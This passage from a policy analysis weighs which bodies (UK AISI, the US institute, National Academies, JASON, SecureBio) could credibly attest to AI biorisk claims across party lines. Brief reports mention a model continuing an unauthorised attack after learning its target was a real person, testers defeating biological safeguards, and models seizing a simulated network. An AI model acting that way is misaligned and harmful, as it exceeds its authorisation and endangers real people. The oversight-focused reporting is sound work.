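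A draft of the broader Great American AI Act would move the institute out of NIST but keep it inside the Department of Commerce, and would authorise $100 million for it. The commerce secretary would still be in charge, so the move would add little independence. The institute might even lose some credibility with scientists, who know NIST for its measurement work.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the institute from the Department of Commerce to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon. They worry that Commerce's duty to promote growth conflicts with safety. The Department of Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which could improve the institute's testing. The Pentagon would be a risky choice because the institute has to persuade both parties, and Republicans rate the Pentagon far more highly than Democrats do.

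The draft would also have the institute license and oversee independent organisations that audit developers, as well as testing models itself. The draft's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have since introduced part of it as a separate bill that would require audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Licensed auditors could give the public a second source if the White House silenced the institute. But an administration that controlled the institute could decide who got a licence, and under the draft, developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

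## The UK AI Security Institute as a witness at home and abroad

UK AISI, which worked with the US institute on the Kimi K3 assessment, has kept publishing findings about American models since officials reportedly told the US institute to stop. According to Transformer, UK AISI had almost six times the US institute's funding and more than three times its staff in mid-2026. Neither US party appoints UK AISI's leaders. But British ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain, and the institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 the White House showed that it could also obstruct the institute's work.

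### The February 2025 renaming

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described the institute's focus as "serious AI risks with security implications". Its first example was the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, followed by cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

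The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. Dstl runs Porton Down, the site of Britain's main research on defence against chemical and biological weapons, so the institute could consult specialists whom few civilian testers can call on.

According to the press release, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but Kyle said that its work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias.

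He was right about biology but not about everything. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had earlier looked at whether AI could reinforce social biases in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on such subjects. Meyer also thought the institute had stopped looking at the risk of AI escaping human control, but this turned out to be wrong. It has since published research on that risk, as well as on political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots.

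Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of the technology industry, warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could clear AI systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. She was mainly worried about AI in defence, but her point applies to any body that vouches for AI systems.

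The government had given her some grounds for concern. In the same press release, it announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services and said that the renamed institute would help to "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake". A different government unit had arranged the partnership, and nothing suggests that it affected any test. Still, a listener could reasonably suspect an institute meant to boost confidence of leaning towards reassuring the public, while another might suspect a body with "security" in its name of looking for threats.

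### The British and American renamings compared

Meyer saw the new name as part of a British effort to align with Trump. The timing fits, since Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. But the American institute kept "safety" in its name for another four months, and the two governments did different things with their institutes.

| | UK AISI | The US institute |
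|---|---|---|
| Renamed | February 2025 | June 2025 |
| Kept | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Chemical weapons, biosecurity, cybersecurity |
| Dropped | Bias | Standards that would limit developers, in Lutnick's account |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office (interior ministry) | Acting as the industry's contact point and opposing foreign regulation |
| Reports on American models since | Continuing | Reportedly halted in June 2026 |
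| Leadership | No known removal by ministers | White House removed a director after four days |

British ministers have interfered with the institute less than American officials have with theirs, but mostly by choice. UK AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no separate legal standing from which to defy a minister. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. The instruction was sensible, but a minister could use the same authority to keep the institute quiet about what it finds.

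Its senior staff are close to the government as well. Transformer reports that Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. These connections probably get the institute a hearing that its American counterpart lacks, but they also make it harder to present the institute as an outsider.

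There is no public evidence that a minister has blocked or rewritten a report by the UK AI Security Institute. A Conservative government set up the institute in November 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. That is a better record than the American institute's, but Labour and the Conservatives have never been far apart on AI testing, and nobody knows how the institute would fare under a government that disliked its findings.

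### What it has published on biology

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. In one experiment, people without expertise wrote laboratory protocols for viral recovery (producing live virus from genetic material), some with access to leading AI models and others with only the internet. The AI group had 4.7 times the other group's odds of writing a feasible protocol (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9).

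That is strong evidence of uplift in writing protocols. The institute scores protocols out of ten and treats any that score below five as missing an essential component. It then tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid.

Journalists made the finding sound stronger than it was. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* said that AI made a feasible protocol "almost five times more likely", but the figure was a ratio of odds, not of likelihoods. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the rate. The article also implied that the institute had tested the whole result in a laboratory. An attester could prevent the confusion about odds by publishing both groups' success rates.

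The finding doesn't contradict the Boston trial, which tested beginners on laboratory work, because writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out.

UK AISI also wrote that in its internal studies, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an ...", and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates with this claim. The people who used the model most may also have been the most determined, and so might have done better anyway. For now readers have to take the institute's word, although it said it hoped to release more of these results.

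The report is much less useful for judging a particular product. It covers models released up to October 2025, combines results from different developers and states that it is not meant to compare them. Even its results on safeguards are anonymous, so readers cannot tell which company had the better protections. Testers needed 10 minutes to defeat the protections against biological misuse on one leading system and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

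The institute published more biological research on 26 October 2026. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with SecureBio, of whether AI agents can recreate specialised biology software whose makers have held back details, sometimes to prevent misuse. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examines removing hazardous data before training a protein model that anyone can download. The method worked selectively, but further training could undo it. This partly weakens the case for releasing such models, which developers sometimes justify by citing this safeguard.

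Neither study reports whether a named chatbot gives serious uplift. The institute's chemical and biological team says it shares findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, so those groups may know much more than the public.

The institute is far more open about cybersecurity. In December 2026 it announced that two versions of OpenAI's Astra model had taken over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. It also admitted that a mistake in the network's setup had made the attack easier. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes another experiment, in which Anthropic's model continued with an unauthorised attack after researchers told it the target was a real person.

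The institute published that about a company whose cooperation it needs, which is decent evidence that it will criticise developers. But its last public biological findings on named American models seem to be from the joint tests of late 2024. Until it publishes a verdict on a current model, even a single sentence with a confidence level, it serves as a witness on biology mainly for governments and companies.

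### Whether the British public would believe it

For its Veracity Index, the research company Ipsos regularly asks Britons whether they trust people in various jobs to tell the truth. In 2023 and 2024, a large majority trusted scientists and roughly half trusted civil servants. Only 10% trusted government ministers in 2023, and 15% in 2024.

UK AISI's scientists are also civil servants who answer to a minister, so its credibility could depend a good deal on who presents its findings. The public would probably trust a finding about biological weapons more if it came from the researcher who ran the test than if it came from the technology secretary.

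The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, surveyed about 4,000 British adults in late 2022. Of these, 41% wanted an independent regulator to have the most responsibility for making sure AI is used safely, more than chose any other body. Two years later, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that risked serious harm.

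UK AISI is not a regulator and cannot stop a model's release. Kyle wrote that the renaming brought it "into line with public expectations", but he cited no survey, and the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the government no longer seemed to treat bias as a priority. As in the United States, public support for oversight does not show that people would believe the body carrying it out.

No published poll seems to have measured how many people have heard of UK AISI, or whether Labour, Conservative and Reform UK voters trust it to different degrees. Most Britons probably couldn't identify it, so the institute can still build its own reputation, but a single ministerial row could determine how the public sees it instead.

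### Access and money

The institute's access to models is its weakest point. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies not to give the institute new models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly helped halt the American institute's reports. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* adds that a British official confirmed the request.

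A US official said the government wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with allies. That is plausible, and nobody has shown that the White House meant to suppress any findings, but the effect on a body trying to verify the models is much the same as if it had. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had to tell a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided Mythos 5.1, although his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

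Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that access returned after 17 days and note that the institute has no legal power to demand a model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that testing would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

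Parliament could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain. This would give the institute some leverage over companies that want British customers, but it would do little about a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations.

Money is less of a problem. In October 2026 ministers promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. They also announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the lab will have up to £300 million in backing from the government and companies. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will each contribute £100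 million of this in credits for using their models.

The lab would be a bad choice of attester because two-thirds of its announced backing comes from companies whose models it would have to judge. Somebody will surely suggest it, since it will be an independent non-profit with biosecurity specialists and access to some of the strongest models. UK AISI could ask the lab's biologists for advice, provided that it published the connection.

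### How Americans might see a British attester

A Democrat who doubts any agency run by Trump's appointees has reason to prefer UK AISI. Suppose she starts out thinking it 50% likely that a model gives no serious uplift. In the earlier model of a suspected attester, a reassuring report raises her belief to 63% if she thinks there is a 50% chance that the attester is independent. If she puts that chance at 80% for UK AISI, the same report from the institute raises her belief to 77%. This gain is useful, but it depends on her having heard of the institute and not minding its ties to industry.

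Those ties are easy to find. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants Britain to be an "honest broker" on AI, but has also told reporters he is looking for a "sweet spot" between encouraging AI and making it safe. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute is well placed to be that broker because neither AI superpower created it. They also want it to help win business for British firms that check AI systems. If it did, sceptics could suspect it of a commercial motive as well as a diplomatic one.

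The institute's links with the security services could put off Americans in either party. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, and an official inquiry later criticised how the dossier had presented the claim. Foreign agencies can also be drawn into American party politics. In March 2017 Trump's press secretary repeated an allegation that GCHQ had helped President Obama to spy on Trump, which GCHQ called "utterly ridiculous".

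There is little direct evidence of how Americans would rate a British tester. International bodies did no better than the federal government in the YouGov survey for Anthropic but ranked near the top in the Bryson Gillette survey, and neither result is about Britain. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 86% of Americans viewed Britain favourably, but that does not mean they would believe its civil servants about a virus.

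In a 2024 Pew survey, about eight in ten Democrats but only about four in ten Republicans thought the United States benefited from belonging to the World Health Organization. The WHO had taken part in a bitter argument about the pandemic, and Trump had attacked it for years. UK AISI starts with less against it because few Americans have any opinion of it, but it could also divide Americans by party. When Burnham promoted common global standards for AI in September 2026, Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". If he described the institute the same way, many Republicans might first hear of it as something their president opposed.

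## National academies, JASON and other expert panels

A panel of American scientists would not require Americans to trust British civil servants, as UK AISI would, and it need not report to a minister. Its members have jobs elsewhere, so an official who dislikes their findings has little leverage over them. But the panel still depends on others to choose its members, pay for the work, show them the withheld evidence and let them publish.

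| Panel | Who appoints it | Who pays | Security clearances | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies committee | The academies | Usually the agency that wants the study, sometimes the academies | Only for studies that need them | Its final report, or a shortened version if parts are secret |
| JASON | Existing members | Federal agencies, by contract | Many members, often at a high level | What the sponsor agrees to release |
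| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity | The health secretary | The NIH | Enough for classified briefings | Its advice, which the government may ignore |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Its private organisers | Foundations and other donors | None through the commission | Anything it is able to learn |
| SecureBio | The developer that invites it | Grants, developers and governments | Not needed for company documents | Its own report, without hazardous details or trade secrets |

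### Appointments and conflicts of interest

The academies have the most formal rules. Under a 1997 amendment to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, they must publish the names and biographies of proposed committee members and invite comments. They can't appoint anyone with a relevant conflict of interest unless they judge it unavoidable and disclose it. A federal agency can't use advice from a committee it managed or controlled.

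These rules depend on people noticing and declaring conflicts. In 2017 Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported that six of the 20 members of an academies committee on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that the committee's report did not disclose. The academies disputed this. The committee rules also don't cover the academies' own fundraising. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the academies, while advising the government on opioids, had taken about $19 million from members of the Sackler family, who owned the maker of the opioid OxyContin.

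JASON works as a contractor, so the open-meeting rules for federal advisory committees do not apply to it, and outsiders know little about how it handles conflicts of interest. It also depends on a sponsor. In 2019 the Pentagon's research office ended its contract with the group, and the National Nuclear Security Administration kept JASON going until a different Pentagon office took over in 2020. Anyone hoping to use JASON for an AI study would first need to confirm who holds the contract now.

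The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity is a federal committee set up in 2004 to advise on biological research that someone could misuse. Its members count as temporary government employees, so they must declare their financial interests and recuse themselves from matters that affect those interests. The NIH runs the board's office and also funds much of the research the board judges. In 2014 the NIH dismissed 11 of the board's members at once, saying it wanted new expertise. Democrats who distrust Kennedy's health department would have little reason to trust a board he appoints.

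The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a private body, despite its official-sounding name. Former politicians and officials started it in 2014, led by the Republican Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, and Joe Lieberman, a former Democratic senator. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been a major funder. The commissioners have included Tom Daschle, whose Senate office received an anthrax letter in 2001, and Jim Greenwood, a former Republican congressman who later ran the biotechnology industry's trade association. They know how Washington works and can speak to both parties, but the commission has no right to see intelligence or a developer's results. It could help publicise a finding that somebody else had checked.

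### The bird flu papers

The biosecurity board has already done a job close to an AI attester's. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, separately altered H5 bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed between people. The NIH had helped fund both teams. *Science* was preparing to publish Fouchier's paper, and *Nature* Kawaoka's, when the government asked the board to review them.

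In November 2011 the board voted unanimously for both journals to publish the main conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It wanted governments to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but feared that the methods could help someone start a pandemic. It also asked for a system to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them.

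Export controls and freedom-of-information law made it hard to share the details with only some people, and the government did not produce a workable system for doing so in time. In February 2012 a WHO meeting of 22 people, many of them flu specialists, favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

The board met again at the end of March. By then it had received revised versions of both papers, a classified briefing from intelligence officials, and evidence that knowing the mutations could help people monitoring flu in birds. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

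Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, wrote to the NIH to complain that the agency had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting in a way that favoured publication, and that some of the experts advising the board had an interest in the outcome. Others were relieved that the papers would appear, since flu researchers had argued that censoring them would slow work on surveillance and vaccines.

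The papers had changed by the second recommendation, and so had the board's options, because nobody could provide the restricted sharing it had first recommended. The reversal therefore does not prove that officials pressured the scientists, but people who heard only the two recommendations could easily conclude that it does.

The vote counts are also less informative than they look. Suppose that members judge independently and that each is right 60% of the time. Each vote in the majority's margin then multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A 12–6 vote multiplies them by about 11, and an 18–0 vote by nearly 1,500. But the members had read the same papers and listened to the same speakers, so neither of the board's unanimous votes justified that much confidence. If Osterholm was right about the speakers, even the 12–6 vote deserves much less weight than the calculation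 suggests.

An expert panel on AI could make its vote more informative by letting some members question the testers separately and write down their views before the group meets. It could also name everyone who briefed it and publish the minority's reasons.

### The FBI's anthrax evidence

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist at Fort Detrick, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. No jury would hear the evidence, so the FBI paid the National Academies to review the science.

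Much of the scientific case concerned RMR-1029, a flask of spores in Ivins's care. The spores in the letters included a few unusual variants. Investigators collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain from laboratories and tested them for four of the mutations behind these variants. Eight samples had all four, and investigators traced all eight to the flask.

The academies' committee reported in February 2011.

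| Question | The committee's answer |
|---|---|
| Had the FBI identified the right strain? | Yes, the Ames strain |
| Had someone added silicon to help the spores disperse? | It found no evidence of this |
| Did the spores come from the flask? | The genetic evidence fitted that explanation but did not prove it |
| How much time and skill did the powder take to make? | The evidence was too weak to say |
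| Did Ivins send the letters? | Outside its task |

The science alone could not support the Justice Department's description of the flask as the parent of the spores in the letters. The committee was concerned that the same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture.

The committee did not review classified material. Near the end of the study, it learned more about tests for anthrax at an overseas site, some of which had given inconsistent signs of the Ames strain. It recommended a review of the relevant classified files. The FBI had given the committee hundreds of pages of new material after seeing a draft. Representative Rush Holt, a Democrat whose New Jersey district included the suspected postbox, accused the bureau of trying to steer the committee.

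The review seems to have changed few prominent people's minds. The FBI and the Justice Department replied that science had only been one part of their case. Holt and Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, took the report as support for a further independent investigation, which Congress never set up. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests and handled their statistics, but this did not settle the argument either.

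Still, the academies took the FBI's money and published a conclusion the FBI would not have chosen, which is useful evidence of independence. Both sides could claim support partly because the committee's task was so narrow. A developer could create the same confusion by asking a panel whether its biological tests were well designed, then announcing that the panel had cleared its model. The panel could prevent this by insisting on being asked directly about uplift, or by stating prominently that it had not assessed it.

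### The academies' study of AI and biology

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for the National Academies to study the risks of AI in biology. The committee was to consider how AI-enabled biological design tools, and the data used to train them, could increase or reduce biosecurity risks. According to the academies' description, the main concern was transmissible agents that could cause epidemics or pandemics. The Department of Defense, the Army Research Office and the academies themselves funded the study.

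The resulting report, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), came out in March 2025. The committee drew on published research and outside experts rather than running its own tests of models. It divided the problem into three uses of AI:

- **Designing molecules such as toxins.** Existing tools could already do this.
- **Making an existing pathogen more harmful.** AI might help with parts of the work, but the tools were limited and there was too little good data linking a pathogen's genes to how it spreads and causes disease.
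- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** No available tool could do it, and the data needed to train one did not exist.

The committee also stressed that turning a computer design into a weapon still requires making and testing the agent, which takes materials, equipment and skill.

The report recommended that the government watch for developments that would change these conclusions, especially new data sets. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) praises this part of the report as a pragmatic alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. The approach is to agree in advance which safeguard will follow if a particular capability or data set appears. A committee member wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth about AI and biology was neither as dire nor as utopian as people claimed.

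The findings concern specialised biological tools, so they provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could guide a beginner through laboratory work or help a trained team plan an attack. The committee could not have seen the withheld evidence behind the claims about Mythos 5, because the model did not exist yet. Anyone who quotes the study to reassure people about a current chatbot is applying it to a question the committee was not asked.

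Part of it also dated quickly. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory, reported that they had used AI to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. The researchers started from a small, well-studied phage and had kept viruses that infect people out of the training data, so this was far from designing a virus that could cause a human pandemic. It was still closer to the third use than many readers of the academies' report would have expected within six months.

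### SecureBio and the unredacted risk report

In 2026 SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that contributed to the tests of Mythos 5, reviewed the biological part of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, including passages that the company had removed from the public version. No academies committee is known to have done anything comparable for a leading chatbot.

A reader with the full text can check whether the deleted passages would change the conclusion. This matters because the public version of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq omitted caveats that appeared in the secret one. But an unredacted report is still the company's account of its own work. MCNAIR, citing SecureBio's review, describes a stronger arrangement in which outsiders see all the unpublished data behind a judgement, get answers to their questions and publicly state their own view of the risk. MCNAIR found no sign that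 any third party had done this for the biological and chemical risks of Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic had given outsiders a version of the model to examine for other risks.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, though not about biology, shows that an invited reviewer with access to private material can disagree with the company that invited it. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It gave METR unpublished material, and METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

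SecureBio has published its rules for assessing models. It refuses payment that depends on the result, discloses its funding, and says when it had too little access to reach a sound judgement. Developers can mark confidential business information for removal before publication but cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio withholds dangerous details itself and states whether the omissions affect its conclusions. A government attester could adopt most of these rules without changing any law.

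SecureBio's finances are more complicated. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists a grant from Coefficient Giving, contracts with the US institute and the European Union's AI Office, fees from AI companies that license its tests, and grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the developers' association that helped to fund the Boston trial. None of this shows bias, and with this mix of funding, no single developer could easily ruin SecureBio by withdrawing.

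Another of SecureBio's activities is harder to reconcile with the role of attester. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio supplied data sets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which developers of several leading models used to filter what those models learned. This is good work that few organisations could have done, but if SecureBio then reviewed such a model, it would partly be judging its own contribution. It could disclose which models it had helped with and leave the final verdict on those to someone else.

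The developer also controls invitations to outside reviewers. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more power under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board, can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

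According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, they did not use the power for the August 2026 report, and he thought they should at least use it next time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an error that Anthropic disclosed in that report. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the biological filters and the records of what they would have caught. Anthropic searched the affected conversations with one of its own models, which marked 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. The company deserves credit for disclosing this, but an outsider could have checked whether the search missed anything.

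Reviewers should also be free to criticise the threshold. Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic's revised definition of CB-2 covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and leaves out other ways it might help someone make a novel weapon. A panel asked only whether the model passes the company's test could answer correctly without mentioning this concern.

### Whether panels stand above party

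Presidents of both parties have asked the academies for advice. In May 2001, George W. Bush's White House asked them to assess the science of climate change. Within a month, they confirmed that the planet was warming, probably mostly because of human activity. Bush accepted much of the science but continued to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the international treaty on emissions.

JASON has a similar record on nuclear weapons. In 1995 its members studied classified evidence on whether the United States could keep its warheads reliable without test explosions, and concluded that it could. The government published a summary, and within days President Clinton announced that he would seek a complete test ban. This is probably the best example of JASON acting as an attester. But the respected panel's finding did not produce agreement between the parties on policy. When the treaty reached the Senate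 in 1999, only four Republicans voted for it. Senators had other objections, including doubts about whether cheating could be detected, so the vote was not simply a rejection of JASON.

The academies have since become a target. Federal agencies had supplied more than half of their income, and in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled dozens of contracts, which led to layoffs. That summer the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The academies funded a quick review themselves and reported in September that the evidence for harm was beyond scientific dispute. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation into whether the review was partisan. The agency still withdrew its finding in February 2026.

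The academies chose to do that study. Supporters could fairly say that answering scientific questions is their job, even when some people dislike the answer. Critics could reply that nobody in government had asked for the study, and that its timing put the academies in the middle of a political fight. Either way, a Republican who followed the dispute would have a new reason to doubt the next academies panel, including one on AI.

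Some distrust could come from the other side. The academies closed their diversity office in early 2025 after Trump's orders on such programmes. Critics saw the closure as yielding to pressure from a government that provided much of the academies' funding.

Republicans also have an older reason for suspicion. In a 2009 Pew survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 55% called themselves Democrats and 6% Republicans. A panel of scientists chosen without regard to politics would therefore probably include very few Republicans. Scientists' party membership affects how a suspicious audience guesses at their motives, though it doesn't show whether the scientists can assess a virology test.

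No recent national poll seems to have measured trust in the National Academies or JASON by party. Pollsters have mostly asked about "scientists" or unnamed "independent experts". If people judge an academies panel as they judge scientists in general, many Republicans would be inclined to trust it, though a smaller share than among Democrats. Trust in the panel would still divide by party, but less than trust in a federal agency does.

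### Slowness, overlap and obscurity

The study of AI and biology came out about 17 months after Biden's order, and by then a new president had revoked the order. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its successor less than three months later, so a committee that took 17 months would report on models that few people still used.

Academies committees can work faster. The 2001 climate review took about four weeks, and the 2025 one took about six. Both dealt with a large published literature that the members already knew, whereas an AI panel would need access agreements, clearances and people who could operate the models. A standing panel could arrange these in advance and be ready to start when a developer finished training a model. SecureBio has shown that outside testers can work to a release schedule. It had access to early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026,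 with the biological filters off. It found that the model beat all the human experts on knowledge tests, but the results from tasks the model did by itself were less conclusive.

A panel can run prepared tests in a week, but not a trial like the one in Boston, which lasted eight weeks. As a compromise, it could issue a provisional finding when a model is released and set a date for a fuller one. The panel could also examine how a developer tests all its models, since those methods change less often than the models do, though a method that was sound when reviewed doesn't guarantee that later tests are done carefully.

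Overlap between panel members and the people they assess is harder to avoid because the field has few experts. The National Academies' published biographies for the AI study include that of Patrick Boyle, who has spent his career at the biotechnology company Ginkgo, advises a venture capital firm that invests in the industry, and had worked on two earlier academies studies of biosecurity. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, was vice-chair of the anthrax committee and sat on the biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute.

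Excluding everyone with a connection would leave a panel that could not do the work. After the conflicts of interest in the COVID-19 origins dispute, though, a panel of only virologists would be a poor choice. Experts with a stake could give evidence without voting. The voting members could include statisticians, laboratory scientists from other fields and people who had designed tests for unrelated technologies, none of them with income from AI developers. They would sometimes miss things a specialist would catch, which is a reason to publish the specialists' objections next to the verdict.

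These bodies cannot quickly become well known. JASON has avoided publicity for most of its history. Sworn testimony or a check by a second body could partly make up for a panel's lack of reputation. The panel could also announce its members' universities, since majorities in both parties trust university scientists, at least on health.

As with UK AISI, few people have yet decided to dislike JASON, while the academies are better known and now have opponents.

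## Choosing attesters for a divided audience

None of the bodies considered so far combines expertise in biology and AI with freedom to publish and a good reputation in both parties. Persuading a divided public of an AI biorisk claim will therefore probably take at least two attesters. The choice of pair matters a lot, because two distrusted bodies can be convincing together if listeners suspect them of opposite biases.

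The choice of attesters is easiest to defend if it follows a fixed order. The first steps are to write down the claim, list the people who need to believe it and what they suspect, and discard the bodies that can't see the evidence or can't speak freely. The remaining steps are to choose a set from the bodies that are left, test that set on the public, and plan for a change of government.

### The claim, the audiences and their suspicions

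The claim should fit in one sentence that names the model, the people it might help, the task and the comparison. For example, "With its safeguards on, this model gives people with a basic science degree no serious help in making a known pathogen, beyond what an internet search would give them." Who doubts a claim depends partly on whether it is reassuring or alarming. This one is reassuring, so the people most likely to doubt it are those who expect the attester to play down danger.

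But the attesters should be in place before the tests are over, when nobody yet knows the result. If a developer waits for the result and then picks whichever body people would most readily believe about it, a sceptic can fairly ask what the other bodies would have said. So the set of attesters has to be credible whatever the result is.

The table below lists five audiences and the bias each might suspect. The entries are informed guesses, because pollsters have asked how much people trust these bodies but not which way people expect the bodies to err.

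| Audience | A federal agency under Trump | UK AISI | A panel of US university scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic voters | Plays down risk to help the industry | No settled view | Little suspicion |
| Republican voters | Little suspicion | Plays up risk to justify global rules | Plays up risk to justify regulation |
| Legislators | Divided by party, but better informed about political interference | Needs developers' consent, so may go easy on them | Divided by party |
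| Biologists | Answers to politicians and has few biologists | Little suspicion if it names its laboratory experts | Depends on members' ties to developers |
| Foreign governments | Protects American companies | Follows Washington | Shares American interests |

Many people would reverse the first column for an Anthropic model, given the administration's quarrel with the company. Trust also divides along lines other than party. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that trust in the CDC's recommendations fell from 77% to 43% among Black adults and from 81% to 50% among Hispanic adults between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

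Doubts about an agency's competence should be listed separately from doubts about its bias. A listener who thinks an agency is biased will discount only the verdict that fits the bias, so adding an attester with the opposite bias can help. It won't help with a listener who thinks the agency doesn't understand virology, because that listener will discount the agency's verdict either way.

### Ruling bodies out

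An attester should have access to the raw test records and be free to publish its conclusion without anyone else's permission. This rules out family doctors and state health departments, however much people trust them, although they could still pass on findings that someone else has checked.

It also raises doubts about the US institute. Its publications have reportedly been halted, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency or cover every leading developer. The institute could return to the list if it had a written right to publish a conclusion.

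Policy researchers disagree about what kind of body should serve as an attester. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites an argument that public auditors with security clearances should run the tests for the most critical risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) prefers private auditors, which can pay higher salaries and grow faster than government agencies, and cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to direct government testing. A set of attesters could sensibly include one body of each kind, since clearances help an auditor get access to the evidence and distance from the government helps the public believe its findings.

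Adding a federally funded research centre to a set of attesters that already had a Pentagon agency in it would bring competence but very little independence. The Federation of American Scientists points out that several of these centres already have secure facilities and technical staff under Defense Department contracts. But a Democrat who distrusts the Pentagon may see one of its contractors as no different from the Pentagon itself.

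### What one attester can do

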